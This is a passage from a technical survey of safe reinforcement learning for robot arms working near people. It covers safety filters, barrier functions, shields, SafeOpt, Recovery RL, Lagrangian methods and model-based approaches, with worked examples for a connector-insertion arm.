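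The force cap does not limit the force of an impact. When the arm hits a surface at speed $v$, the force peaks at about $v\sqrt{mk}$, where $m$ is the effective mass of the moving parts and $k$ is the stiffness of the surface, not counting the controller's own push. With a mass of 4 kg and a stiffness of 50,000 newtons per metre, the peak is 224 newtons at 0.5 metres per second and 22 newtons at 0.05 metres per second. The arm therefore needs a low speed limit near the board as well as the force cap.

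Workspace limits keep a robot's arm away from fixed objects. *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold* (Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues, 2024) used 21 limits for a robot that plays air hockey. Fourteen keep its seven joints within their ranges, and the others stop the hand, elbow and shoulder from hitting the table.

These limits should be enforced in a controller that training cannot change. They are reliable partly because they are simple, but they are the same whatever the arm is touching. A force of forty newtons may be fine for pushing a plug into a socket but too much if a fingertip is caught against the socket's edge.

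### Keeping clear of people

ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, offers two main ways for a moving robot to share a space with people. Power and force limiting allows contact but keeps it too weak to injure anyone. Speed and separation monitoring requires the robot to stop before a person can touch it. The 2025 revision of the standard added guidance on collaborative robots that ISO had previously published separately.

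The separation required depends on how far the person and the robot can travel before the robot is at rest:

$$S=v_h(t_r+t_b)+v_r t_r+d_b+\text{measurement error}$$

The person moves at speed $v_h$ and the robot at $v_r$. The robot takes $t_r$ to react and $t_b$ to brake, and $d_b$ is its braking distance. Suppose a hand moves at 2 metres per second and the connector arm at 0.5, and the arm reacts in 0.1 seconds and brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared. The arm then needs 70 cm of separation plus an allowance for measurement error. If the arm slows to 0.05 metres per second, it still needs about 25 cm, almost all because of the hand's speed.

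A worker sitting beside the board would often be closer than 70 cm. If the arm could only run at full speed or stop, it would spend much of the day stopped. A more practical design uses separation monitoring for the fast approach and force limiting for the slow insertion. Separation monitoring cannot protect a hand that the gripper hides from the cameras.

### Control barrier functions

A safety filter must be able to tell whether a proposed action would take the robot out of the safe set. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes filters that do this with barrier functions, reachability analysis or prediction.

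A barrier function $h(s)$ measures how much margin is left. It is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. The filter allows an action only if

$$\dot h(s,a)\ge-\alpha\,h(s)$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which the margin changes and $\alpha$ is a positive rate constant. The robot may use up margin quickly when it has plenty, and must slow down as it approaches the edge.

For the connector arm, let the gap $h$ be the distance to the worker's hand minus the minimum permitted distance. If $h$ is 0.10 m and $\alpha=2$ per second, the gap may shrink by at most $2\times0.10=0.20$ m/s. If the hand is still and the policy outputs an approach speed of 0.50 m/s, the filter cuts it to 0.20 m/s. At the next decision, a tenth of a second later, the gap is 0.08 m and the speed cap is 0.16 m/s. After a second, the gap is about 1 cm and the cap is about 2 cm/s, so the arm slows almost to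 a stop without crossing the minimum distance.

The engineer chooses $\alpha$. A larger value lets the arm work faster near people but makes it brake later. At $\alpha=10$, the cap at the same gap would be 1 metre per second, and the arm could close the whole 0.10 m before its next decision.

If the hand moves towards the arm at 0.30 metres per second, the gap shrinks too fast even when the arm is still, so the arm has to back away at 0.10 metres per second. If the hand moves at 2 metres per second, the arm has to back away at 1.8. It may be unable to move that fast, and barrier conditions work only while the robot has an action that satisfies them.

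A sensing delay makes the gap look larger than it is. Suppose a distance reading shows a gap of 0.10 m but is 0.2 seconds old. An arm approaching a still hand at 0.20 metres per second has moved 0.04 m since then, so the true gap is 0.06 m. The speed cap should be 0.12 metres per second, but the filter still allows 0.20. At 0.50 metres per second, the arm would already have closed the gap. The filter can correct for the arm's own movement, which the joint sensors measure with little delay, but not for the person's movement since the last reading. A hand moving at 2 metres per second covers 0.40 m in that time, four times the measured gap, so the filter has to subtract from every reading the farthest the hand could have moved.

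Liu and colleagues measured how much a robot benefits from knowing how obstacles move. In a simulation with ten obstacles that circled at up to half the robot's top speed, the robot reached its target without a collision in all 1,000 episodes when it knew their exact velocities. Its success rate fell to 93% when it estimated velocities from successive noisy positions, and to 55% when it treated the obstacles as stationary. When the obstacles moved at up to one and a half times the robot's top speed, it succeeded in 87% of episodes even with exact velocities.

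The example also assumes that the arm can change its speed instantly. A real arm needs time to brake, and a barrier based only on distance does not account for this. Liu and colleagues therefore treat $\dot h+\alpha h$ as a second barrier, which depends on both distance and speed. The filter then limits the arm's acceleration before the arm is moving too fast for the remaining gap.

### Reachability and predicted stops

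Finding a valid barrier function can be difficult. Reachability analysis instead calculates the safe set directly. In its classical form, it divides the possible states into a grid and works backwards from the harmful ones, marking every state from which no action can prevent harm. The unmarked states form the safe set, and the filter blocks any action that would take the robot out of it.

This is the most permissive test a filter can apply, but the calculation quickly becomes impossible as the number of dimensions grows. Oh and colleagues put its practical limit at about six continuous dimensions. An arm with seven joints has 14, a position and a velocity for each joint, and a grid with 100 points along each dimension would have $10^{28}$ points. The board and the worker's hand would add more dimensions.

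Prediction requires less computation because it considers only the robot's current situation. Before the robot acts, the filter calculates a trajectory that starts with the proposed action and ends in a safe state, usually a full stop. If the robot could hit something along that trajectory, it instead carries out the stop verified at the previous check. The robot takes a new action only if the filter has verified a way to stop afterward, so it always has a safe way to stop, as long as it started in a safe state and the predictions cover everything that can happen.

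Stopping the robot does not remove every hazard. If an impedance-controlled arm freezes while its target position is below the surface of the board, it keeps pressing on the board. During the insertion, the backup policy should release the pressure before it holds the arm still.

### Masking, replacing or projecting an action

Once a filter has found an action unsafe, it needs another one. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish three approaches. In the barrier example, where the policy proposes 0.50 metres per second and the cap is 0.20, they work as follows:

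| Approach | What the arm does | What the filter needs |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | The policy can choose only from speeds up to 0.20 | The whole set of safe actions before the policy chooses |
| Replacement | It stops, or takes a safe action chosen at random | One safe action |
| Projection | It moves at 0.20, the closest safe speed | A measure of distance between actions, and a search for the closest safe one |

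Projection preserves most of the policy's intended action, but the search for a safe action has to finish in time, and an inexact answer may be unsafe. Replacing the action with a stop is cruder but much easier to verify. Krasowski and colleagues compared the approaches on balancing a pendulum and stabilising a simulated quadrotor. All prevented violations, and replacement performed best on average across five learning algorithms. Those tasks are far simpler than inserting a connector, and the ranking could change for an arm that has to stop and recover every time the filter replaces an action.

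### A shield for arms near people

In *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, Thumm and Althoff combined prediction with replacement to protect a person near a robot arm. Their filter, called a shield, applies speed and separation monitoring as set out in a 2021 draft of ISO 10218.

The policy chooses a new target for the arm's six joints every 200 milliseconds, and the shield checks the motion every 4 milliseconds. For each check, the shield takes the next small part of the intended movement and adds a complete stop. It then calculates all the space the arm will sweep through and all the space the person could occupy before the stop ends, assuming that no human joint moves faster than 2 metres per second. If the two spaces don't overlap, the arm continues; otherwise, it brakes along its path. A check takes half a millisecond on average,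 because the shield represents limbs and robot links as capsules (cylinders with rounded ends), whose overlap is easy to calculate.

Checking every 4 milliseconds lets the arm work closer to people. If the shield checked only once per policy decision, it would have to account for everything a person could do in the next 200 milliseconds. With the faster checks, the arm can start a movement and abandon it partway through if the person comes closer.

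Thumm and Althoff tested the shield in simulation, with a recording of a real person walking up to a table and using a wrench. When the arm had to reach random targets, a policy without the shield caused a dangerous collision in about 20% of episodes. A policy with the shield caused none, and both policies finished at about 65% success. Most of the shielded arm's failures happened because a person was blocking the target. In about 10% of episodes, the person walked into the arm after it had stopped, which the safety requirement permits.

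The shield made a larger difference when the direct route always led through the person. The unshielded policy collided in almost every episode during the first half of training and never learned to reach the target. The shielded policy learned to go around the person. Collisions no longer ended its episodes, so its training could include what happened after a near miss.

The shield allows for any human movement within the speed limit, so the guarantee holds even if the recorded person behaves atypically. It requires that people stay within that limit, that the error in measuring their position has a known bound, and that the arm follows its planned trajectory exactly. The simulation met these conditions by design. Thumm and Althoff left tests on a real arm for later work.

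### Reducing the number of overrides

Stopping a robot abruptly can prevent an injury, but frequent hard braking wears the machine, startles the person beside it and takes time to recover from. In *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023) tried to prevent the need for such overrides, which they call interventions.

Before the robot starts to move, their method checks whether it can complete the whole action and then stop, given everywhere that people or obstacles could be by then. The shield on its own checks only whether the robot can carry out the next small step and then stop. If the whole action fails the check, the program either tries random alternatives until one passes or looks for a similar action that does. The original shield keeps running, so a poor choice wastes time but doesn't make the robot unsafe.

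In a simulated reaching task near a person, the shield alone overrode 2.5% of the policy's actions, and up to 7.5% early in training. Both versions of the new check reduced this to around 0.25%, or about one override instead of ten in an episode of 400 actions. Random alternatives did not reduce performance, and nearby actions reduced it slightly. Random search did worse in a navigation benchmark, where it often failed to find an action that passed. Thumm and colleagues also ran the policies on a real arm, but they showed this in a video and gave no counts.

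A simpler approach is to subtract a penalty from the reward for each override, so that the policy learns to avoid overrides. In one navigation task, a penalty of 0.01 had no effect on the number of overrides, while a penalty of 0.1 made the policy avoid them so strongly that it performed much worse at the task. Krasowski and colleagues, however, found that a penalty improved training on the pendulum and the quadrotor. The right size evidently depends on the task, and finding it takes repeated training runs, which are expensive on a physical arm.

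### Exploring along the constraint

Instead of correcting unsafe actions, a designer can change what the policy's outputs mean so that every output is safe. Liu and colleagues do this with a method called ATACOM. They write each limit as $k(s)\le0$ and add a slack variable $\mu$, which measures the remaining room:

$$k(s)+\mu=0,\qquad \mu\ge0$$

The combinations of $s$ and $\mu$ that satisfy the equation form a surface, the constraint manifold. The policy chooses a direction of movement along this surface. During any such movement, the changes in $k$ and $\mu$ cancel out, and the method slows changes in $\mu$ as $\mu$ approaches zero. Far from a limit, the policy's outputs have their ordinary effect. As the robot nears the worker's hand, the same output would move it less and less towards the hand but almost as much sideways. The learning algorithm can then add random noise to the policy's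 outputs as usual, without a backup policy or a search for the nearest safe action.

Liu and colleagues used ATACOM to continue training an air hockey policy on a real robot arm. The policy scored in 87% of attempts in simulation but only 12% on the real table, where the puck and the arm behaved differently. After 3,000 more attempts over about 24 hours, its success rate rose to 71%, compared with 30% for a conventional planner. The largest violation of the limits in the periodic tests was close to zero. This is a rare example of a robot exploring on hardware within programmed limits, although the limits protected the arm and the table, not a person.

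In an earlier study, *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Dynamic High-Dimensional Robotic Tasks* (2022), Liu, Zhang and colleagues tested the method near a person. A robot delivered a cup while the person reached for objects on the same table and ignored the robot. In 25 trials there were no collisions, and 96% of deliveries succeeded without a spill. With so few trials, the true collision rate could still be as high as 11%, at the 95% confidence level. The policy had already finished training in simulation, so the trials tested the limits during use rather than during exploration. That training averaged about nine collisions in two million simulated steps.

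The robot relied on motion capture to locate the person, and Liu, Zhang and colleagues state that the method needs near-perfect perception and a controller that tracks commands accurately. In the 2024 study's air hockey simulation, 0.1% of episodes violated a limit even with a correct model of the arm, mainly because the controller ran only 50 times a second and did not follow commands exactly. Violations generally became more frequent when the model overstated the arm's top speed, because ATACOM then issued commands that the arm couldn't carry out and the lower-level controller cut them to the real speed limit.

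The layers of protection can therefore interfere with each other. If the connector arm's filter commands a retreat at 0.30 metres per second and a lower layer caps all movement at 0.20, the arm will retreat too slowly, even though each layer works as designed. The filter needs to account for every limit set by the layers below it. ATACOM would also have to run in the arm's fast control loop, because it assumes nearly continuous control and 10 decisions a second is too slow.

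### Filters trained in simulation

Some robots are too complicated for anyone to write down a barrier or calculate a safe set by hand. For these robots, a neural network can learn an approximate filter from simulated accidents. The network estimates how close the robot will come to failure if it takes a given action in a given state and then does its best to avoid failing. The same training also produces a backup policy.

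Oh and colleagues compared two ways to use such a network on a simulated car. The first filter relied on the network's estimate and allowed some violations, though fewer than learning methods without a filter. The second simulated each proposed action followed by the backup policy, checked that the car came to a safe stop, and allowed no violations across five training runs in each of two tasks. The network was equally imperfect in both cases, but the second filter needed to find only one safe stop, which the simulator could verify. On a real arm, this check would be only as reliable as the simulator's model of friction, contact and the worker.

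In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a learned filter on a four-legged robot playing a touchdown game against a person, in which one player tried to reach a line and the other tried to stop them. The robot broke the safety rules if it fell, left the field or initiated a collision. The researchers trained the filter against a simulated opponent that tried to make the robot fail. When the filter blocks an action, it searches for the closest action that its network rates as safe. If it finds none, the backup policy takes over.

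The robot avoided violations in eight of ten trials as attacker and nine of ten as defender, and it achieved its aim in seven trials in each role. This was the best overall record of the methods tested. A rival method had no violations in defence, but mostly wandered across the field and never held the attacker off. Three violations in 20 trials would be far too many for a robot working beside someone. The test was unusually hard because the human opponent was trying to beat the robot, but a network that has learned to recognise danger still does not provide the kind of guarantee that a verified stop does.

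FAITH, a filter for a humanoid robot that was also trained in simulation, has less evidence to support it. The paper claims no formal guarantee and reports only qualitative hardware trials, so there is no failure rate to compare with the four-legged robot's. On either kind of robot, the force and speed limits in the lower layers should not depend on the network.

### Whether filters make learning worse

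Researchers have often argued that a filter harms learning because it prevents the policy from trying actions that might turn out to be useful. Oh and colleagues proved that this cost is not inevitable. They treat the filter $\phi$ as part of the environment. When the policy proposes $a$, the probability of each next state is

$$P_\phi(s'\mid s,a)=P(s'\mid s,\phi(s,a))$$

and the reward changes in the same way. From the learner's point of view, it's an ordinary environment in which some actions have milder effects than expected. An algorithm that converges in ordinary environments of this type therefore converges in this one too.

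The best policy under a perfect filter also performs exactly as well as the best safe policy without one. The filter leaves every safe action unchanged, so it doesn't make the best safe policy any worse. No filtered policy can do better, because the filter only outputs safe actions.

The proof depends on several assumptions:

- The filter is perfect, so it blocks every action that leaves the largest possible safe set and no others.
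- Every training episode starts inside that set.
- The environment, the reward and the filter do not change over time.
- Rewards are bounded.

The connector arm can easily meet the last of these, and it can usually start each attempt at rest and clear of the worker. The others fail on real robots. A filter designed for the fastest possible hand movement will block many harmless actions, because most hand movements are slower. A learned filter can block safe actions and allow dangerous ones. The environment also changes as gripper pads wear down, new batches of boards arrive and the worker gets used to the arm. Finally, the filter acts on late and incomplete measurements, whereas the proof assumes that it acts on the true state.

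Even if all the assumptions held, the proof would concern only the end of training, not how many attempts the arm needs to get there. An engineer may care more about the number of attempts than about the final optimum.

Experiments suggest that filtering's effect on learning speed depends on the task and on how cautious the filter is. Thumm and Althoff's unprotected policy learned slightly faster than the shielded one when targets were random, but failed when a person blocked the route. In one of the tasks used by Oh and colleagues, the car earned more reward by driving fast near a wall, and filtering sped up learning because it kept the car from wasting attempts on crashes. In one of Liu and colleagues' simulations, a setting that strongly restricted movement well before the limit prevented the robot from ever hitting an obstacle, but also from reaching its target in time.

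The objection holds for overcautious filters. If the worker usually rests a hand 5 cm from the socket and the filter requires 10 cm of clearance, training cannot teach the arm to insert the plug. The engineer should check where the overrides occur before blaming the learning algorithm. Better sensing or a different hand position for the worker may recover more performance than changing the policy.

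### Using the same filter in training and at work

If an engineer trained the policy in simulation without the filter and added the filter only at deployment, the policy would keep proposing actions that the filter rejects. The arm might approach the socket past the worker's hand, stop, and try the same route again, because the policy never learned what to do after an override.

Wu and colleagues tested this by adding their filter to four policies that had trained without it. In a version of the game where both robots tried to reach the opposite line, the filter raised the share of simulated games without a violation by up to 22 percentage points and changed win rates by no more than 7 points. Results were worse in the version with an attacker and a defender, where the policy that had been winning 68% of games won only 46% with the filter and was no safer. A policy that had trained with the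 filter won 77.5%. The filter was the same in each case, so its restrictions alone do not explain the poor results; the policies trained without it had not learned to work within those restrictions.

Removing a filter after training is more dangerous. If a policy proposed moving at 0.50 metres per second near a hand and the filter slowed the robot to 0.20, the policy may still have received a reward for a successful insertion. The training data doesn't include the consequences of moving at 0.50, so the policy doesn't learn to stop proposing that speed. The guarantee in Oh and colleagues' proof applies to the policy and the filter together, and the policy alone may be unsafe.

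The same problem can arise when the engineer changes a setting. If a new camera shortens the sensing delay, the filter can safely allow faster movement, and proposals it used to cut will now reach the motors. After any such change, the engineer has to treat the combination of learned policy and filter as a new policy.

### Which action to store

When the filter changes an action, the arm could store either the proposed action or the executed one in its replay buffer. In the barrier example, the policy proposed 0.50 metres per second and the arm moved at 0.20.

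Storing the proposed action treats the filter as part of the environment, and Thumm and Althoff do it this way. The critic learns what happens when the policy proposes 0.50 with the filter in place, which is the right quantity to learn if the filter will always be there. Learning algorithms that adjust the probability of the action the policy sampled also need the proposal, since the policy never sampled 0.20.

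The drawback is that the filter can turn different proposals into the same action. If speeds of 0.30, 0.50 and 0.90 all become 0.20, the critic should give them equal values, which provides the policy with no direction for improvement. A small penalty for overrides would separate them, which may be why penalties sometimes help. ATACOM largely avoids the problem because the action changes smoothly with its output, and Liu and colleagues can calculate that change directly. Stored proposals also become misleading when the filter changes, because 0.50 may no longer result in 0.20.

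Storing the executed action gives a true record of the physics. Moving at 0.20 has the same effect whichever filter chose it, so the data remain useful after a change of settings. But the critic then receives no data about the actions that the filter blocks. It may overestimate their value, and the policy will drift towards them. To prevent this, the training program has to apply the filter to the next action when it updates the critic, using

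$$r+\gamma\,Q\big(s',\phi(s',\pi(s'))\big)$$

as the value to aim for, and do the same when it improves the policy. This means running the filter on every stored state that the program replays, which may be too slow if each check involves planning a trajectory.

Human corrections need different treatment from the filter's. RL Token stores the person's action instead of the policy's, which makes sense because the person, unlike the filter, will not be there to correct every later attempt.

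For the connector arm, the simplest solution is to record the proposed action, the executed action, the filter's settings and whether the filter overrode the policy. The training program can use the proposed actions while the filter stays the same and switch to the executed actions if the filter changes. Comparing the proposed and executed actions also shows where the policy and the filter disagree most often.

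## Exploring when the hazards must be learned

A filter can block only the hazards that the engineer has described. Suppose a new batch of connectors has a plastic latch that snaps at 25 newtons, well below the arm's 40-newton limit, and nobody has mentioned it. The arm has to learn from its own attempts that the latch is weak, and the engineer would like it to learn this without breaking any latches.

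### Why safe exploration needs prior knowledge

Without prior knowledge, no method can rule out harm the first time the arm meets an unknown hazard. Until the arm has pressed harder than 20 newtons, its data look the same whether or not the batch has the fragile latch, so more computing power does not help. An algorithm that tries 30 newtons will break the fragile latch if the batch has one, while an algorithm that never does will not learn that 30 newtons is safe if the batch has none. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes safety without prior knowledge as generally ill-posed, because nobody can certify a policy without assuming something about how the robot and its surroundings behave.

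Methods differ in the knowledge they require. SafeOpt needs a setting that the engineer knows to be safe and a limit on how abruptly safety can change between settings. Recovery RL needs recorded examples of failure. Model-based methods need a safe policy, even one that performs poorly, and a bound on the error in the robot's model of its own dynamics. Lagrangian training can start without any of these, but it does not guarantee safety during learning.

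### SafeOpt: growing a region of safe settings

SafeOpt, an algorithm from 2015, tunes a few numerical settings and tries only those it can show to be safe. It models safety with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an estimate $\mu(x)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(x)$ for every setting $x$. The standard deviation is small near settings that the robot has tested and grows with distance from them. SafeOpt relies on the pessimistic estimate

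$$l(x)=\mu(x)-\beta\,\sigma(x)$$

where a larger $\beta$ makes it more cautious.

As *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) explains, the original algorithm assumes a set of known safe settings and a known Lipschitz constant $L$, the fastest rate at which safety can change. A new setting $x'$ joins the safe region if some setting $x$ already in the region satisfies

$$l(x)-L\,d(x,x')\ge h$$

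where $d(x,x')$ is the distance between the two settings and $h$ is the safety threshold.

Suppose, with illustrative figures, that the engineer is tuning the speed at which the plug meets the board. The safety measure is the share of the 40-newton force limit left unused, so the safety threshold is zero. Tests at 6 cm per second show a margin of at least 0.3, and the engineer believes that the margin falls by at most 1.5 for each extra 10 cm per second. The engineer can then raise the speed by $0.3/1.5=0.2$ units of 10 cm per second, or 2 cm per second. The steps get smaller as the arm approaches the force limit. If tests at 8 cm per second show a margin of at least 0.1, the next step can be only about 0.7 cm per second.

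The rule works only if the safety measure gives some warning. A record of whether the latch has broken jumps from no to yes at 25 newtons, so no finite $L$ describes it. How far the latch bends would be a better measure, because it increases gradually before the latch snaps.

Within the safe region, SafeOpt considers settings that might be the best and settings whose results might enlarge the region. Of these, it tests the one with the most uncertain result. *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) points out that this can waste trials, because the region expands in every direction, including towards settings already known to be worse. The paper's method expands the region only towards settings that might still be the best.

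Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, used a version of SafeOpt to tune two gains on a small commercial quadrotor. The gains set how strongly the controller reacts to position error and velocity. In each five-second experiment, the quadrotor had to move one metre. Some of the 10,000 candidate pairs of gains would certainly have crashed it.

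SafeOpt started from a stable but poor pair of gains for a quadrotor and ran 30 experiments, none of which fell below the safety threshold. The final gains produced a fast, smooth response. An ordinary optimiser would have started with the pair whose result was most uncertain, and that pair makes the quadrotor unstable.

The result is encouraging, but it does not establish a low failure rate. Berkenkamp and colleagues used $\beta=2$, which leaves about a 2.3% chance that a setting exactly on the edge of the safe region is unsafe, even if the Gaussian process is correct. If all 30 experiments had been on that edge, with independent errors, the chance of at least one violation would have been about 50%. Most experiments are further inside the region, but an engineer who plans hundreds of trials needs a larger $\beta$.

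They also defined safety as adequate performance, because an unstable quadrotor performs badly. The connector arm needs a separate measure of harm. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) extends SafeOpt to handle several safety constraints that are separate from performance.

SafeOpt becomes impractical as the number of settings grows. The quadrotor search used 100 values for each of two gains, and at the same resolution six settings would have $10^{12}$ combinations. SafeOpt could tune the connector arm's approach speed and pushing force, but not the thousands of weights in a neural network.

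### Recovery RL: learning from examples of failure

Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, trained a safety critic, a network that estimates the probability of future harm. Its target value is

$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s_t,a_t)=c_t+(1-c_t)\,\gamma_{\text{risk}}\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_{\text{risk}}(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\big]$$

where $c_t$ is 1 in a harmful state and 0 otherwise. The attempt ends at the first harmful state, so the value always lies between 0 and 1.

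One policy learns the task and ignores safety. When the critic estimates that the risk of the task policy's proposed action is above a threshold $\varepsilon_{\text{risk}}$, a second policy, called the recovery policy, acts instead. The recovery policy learns to choose actions that reduce the estimated risk. The robot returns to the task policy when the estimated risk of its proposed actions falls below the threshold again.

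The discount $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ determines how early the warning comes. If it is 0.9, an inevitable collision has a value of about 0.21 when it is 15 decisions away and 0.19 when it is 16 away. With a threshold of 0.2, the connector arm would get a second and a half of warning. A higher discount gives earlier warning, but Thananjeyan and colleagues found that raising it too far makes the critic rate almost everything as risky.

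The critic needs examples of harm to learn to predict it. The researchers deliberately collected these, for instance by starting the robot in various places and steering it towards the nearest obstacle. In a simulated task where an arm had to pull out a block without toppling its neighbours, 1,000 recorded transitions were enough for good performance, and smaller sets gave worse results. The method did much worse without any pretraining on these examples, while switching off further updates to the critic and backup policy during the task had far less effect.

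For the connector arm, an engineer could press on scrap boards until they crack and record the forces. The engineer should not injure people's hands to collect similar data, so protecting people still depends on the programmed filter.

Thananjeyan and colleagues tested Recovery RL on the da Vinci Research Kit, a surgical robot with delicate, imprecise cable-driven arms. Using images from an overhead camera, the robot had to move the tip of its instrument to within 2 mm of a target without touching 3D-printed obstacles. They ran each algorithm three times and counted successes and collisions during training. Recovery RL's ratio of successes to collisions was about three times that of the next best method. In six simulated tasks, its ratio was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method.

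This measure counts extra successes as well as fewer collisions, so a threefold improvement does not mean a third as many collisions. The method also did not prevent all harm. In most tasks, the backup policy was already in control when violations happened, so the critic had detected the danger but the backup policy could not escape it. A lower threshold would give the backup policy control earlier. The researchers suggest that the same warning could be used to call a human supervisor.

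Their results also favour storing the task policy's proposed action when a backup policy replaces it. When they trained the task policy on the executed actions instead, it rarely completed the task.

### Lagrangian training: raising a penalty until the budget is met

Lagrangian methods turn a limit on harm into a penalty whose size adjusts automatically. With a budget $d$ for the average cost, the policy maximises

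$$J_r(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi)-d\big)$$

where $J_r$ is its expected reward and $J_c$ its expected cost. After each batch of attempts, the algorithm updates the penalty:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(\hat J_c-d)\big)$$

Here $\hat J_c$ is the average cost measured in that batch and $\eta$ is a step size. The penalty rises while the cost is over budget and falls while it is under.

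The robot therefore has to exceed the budget before the penalty rises. Suppose the budget lets the connector arm push too hard once per attempt on average, but its policy does so five times. The penalty starts at zero, $\eta$ is 0.1, and each batch contains 100 attempts. Each batch adds $0.1\times(5-1)=0.4$ to the penalty. If the policy changes its behaviour only when the penalty reaches 2, the arm runs five batches first and pushes too hard 2,500 times instead of the 500 that the budget allows.

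A larger step size shortens this period but can raise the penalty so much that the arm stops touching the board. Its cost then falls below the budget, the penalty shrinks, and the arm starts pressing hard again. The average cost over a long run may meet the budget even if many individual policies exceed it.

A high initial penalty can help, but someone has to choose its value. Thananjeyan and colleagues tuned the penalties in their comparison methods heavily and still found the results sensitive to the values. In many simulations, those methods completed about as many tasks as Recovery RL but caused much more harm. One of them subtracted a fixed penalty from the reward for each violation, and they noted how well it worked for such a simple method.

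Lagrangian training is much more useful when the early violations happen in a model instead of on the robot. The hardware version of *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses a Lagrangian method to adjust its policy on simulated attempts in a learned model before the robot runs it. Violations during this adjustment damage nothing, but the robot's safety then depends on how accurate the model is.

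### Policy priors: exploring with a safe fallback

A model-based method learns to predict the next state from the current state and action. It also estimates how wrong each prediction could be. The plausible models at episode $n$ are those within the error bounds:

$$\mathcal F_n=\{f:\ |f(s,a)-\mu_n(s,a)|\le\beta_n\,\sigma_n(s,a)\}$$

where $\mu_n$ is now the predicted next state. The method is pessimistic about safety, so it judges harm as if an unfavourable model were true. It is optimistic about reward, so it favours actions with uncertain results because they might turn out to be better.

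Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, combined these ideas with a prior policy, a cautious policy from simulation or recorded data. Their algorithm, SOOPER, lets the robot try a new action only if the prior policy could take over afterwards without exceeding the budget:

$$c_{<t}+\gamma^t\,Q_c(s_t,a_t)<d$$

The first term is the discounted cost the robot has already incurred in this episode. $Q_c$ is the predicted future cost if the robot takes the proposed action and then follows the prior policy, plus a penalty for uncertainty in the model.

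Suppose the budget is 10 and the connector arm has already incurred a cost of 4 (ignoring the discount). The model predicts a further cost of 3, and the uncertainty penalty is 2. The total is 9, so the arm may try the action. If the penalty were 4, the total would be 11 and the prior policy would act instead. As the arm collects more data, the penalty shrinks and the new policy can take more actions.

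The new policy trains in the learned model, where an episode ends whenever the real robot would have switched to the prior policy. The new policy then receives a cautious estimate of the reward the prior policy would have earned from there, so it learns to avoid the switch when it can safely do better. It also receives a bonus for visiting uncertain states, which produces data that enlarge the safe region.

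Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the robot's expected cost stays within the budget in every episode. They also prove that its average shortfall from the best safe policy shrinks over time. The proofs assume the following:

- The prior policy meets the budget under every model that is plausible at the start.
- The dynamics, reward and cost have known limits on how fast they change.
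- The dynamics belong to a known class of smooth functions, with a known bound on their complexity.
- Random disturbances follow a Gaussian distribution.

In simulation, SOOPER stayed within its cost budget in all five tasks, including one with a walking humanoid, where the real dynamics differed from those the prior policy had trained on. The comparison methods included two standard ways to train under a cost budget, one of them Lagrangian, that do not guarantee safety during learning. SOOPER performed at least as well as any method that met the constraints.

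The hardware test used a remote-controlled race car that made 60 decisions a second and had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Its prior policy came from a simulator. In five training runs, the car stayed within its safety limit throughout and ended with roughly twice the prior policy's reward. In a repeat of the experiment, a prior policy trained on 25,000 recorded transitions, about ten minutes of driving, also improved safely.

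A useful fallback speeds up learning as well as limiting harm. In a simulated navigation task, SOOPER learned faster than an established method that braked whenever an action looked too risky. Both started with the same partly trained policy, and both stayed safe. For the connector arm, a policy that backs off and inserts the connector gently would be a better fallback than one that only stops.

SOOPER's budget discounts later harm, so the engineer would need a discount factor very close to 1 for an insertion, where the risky contact comes last.

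### Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning: one policy, many possible worlds

The algorithm in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, SBSRL, does not switch to a fallback partway through an episode. Instead, it draws $M$ possible models of the dynamics and chooses a policy that is safe in all of them:

$$J_c(\pi,f^m)\le d-\Delta\quad\text{for every } m=1,\dots,M$$

The reduction $\Delta$ allows for the difference between the closest sampled model and the real robot. Suppose the reduced budget is 15 and five models predict costs of 8, 9, 10, 11 and 17 for the same policy. A method that relied on the average, 11, would run the policy, but SBSRL rejects it because the fifth model's prediction exceeds the budget.

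SBSRL also encourages exploration with a constraint instead of a bonus. The total uncertainty of the states each policy is expected to visit must reach a minimum. If the policy with the highest predicted reward already meets this minimum, the constraint has no effect. When no safe policy can meet it, the robot has little left to learn within its safe region and exploration ends.

The paper proves that, when the model is a Gaussian process, every policy meets the budget with high probability and exploration ends after a finite number of episodes. The final policy is close to the best one the robot could safely reach. The proof needs at least one starting policy that stays below the budget by some margin under every model plausible at the start.

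The required accuracy shows how far the proof is from a physical arm. The closest sampled model may differ from the true dynamics by at most

$$\zeta<\frac{\sigma_w\,\Delta_0}{\sqrt{n}\;T^2\,C_{\max}}$$

where $\sigma_w$ is the size of the random disturbances, $\Delta_0$ the unused part of the budget under the starting policy, $n$ the number of state dimensions, $T$ the number of decisions and $C_{\max}$ the largest cost of one decision. For an arm with 16 state dimensions and 300 decisions, $\Delta_0=1$ and $C_{\max}=1$, the error must be less than 1/360,000 of the typical disturbance. The number of samples needed to guarantee such a close match grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The paper acknowledges that its bound can be large and reports that far fewer samples work in practice. The simulations with Gaussian processes used 30, and the race car used five neural networks.

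In those simulations, which involved swinging up a pendulum and a pole on a cart, SBSRL stayed within the cost limit in every episode. A version that checked only the average model exceeded the limit in both tasks.

The hardware test used a similar race car task. The researchers collected 25,000 transitions with a safe but mediocre policy, trained the models on them, and let the car learn for 75 episodes in each of three runs. The state and action together had nine dimensions, and adding recent measurements and commands to compensate for delays brought the total to 45. The car improved on its starting policy and kept within its budget, while a version that used only the average cost estimate caused more costly collisions.

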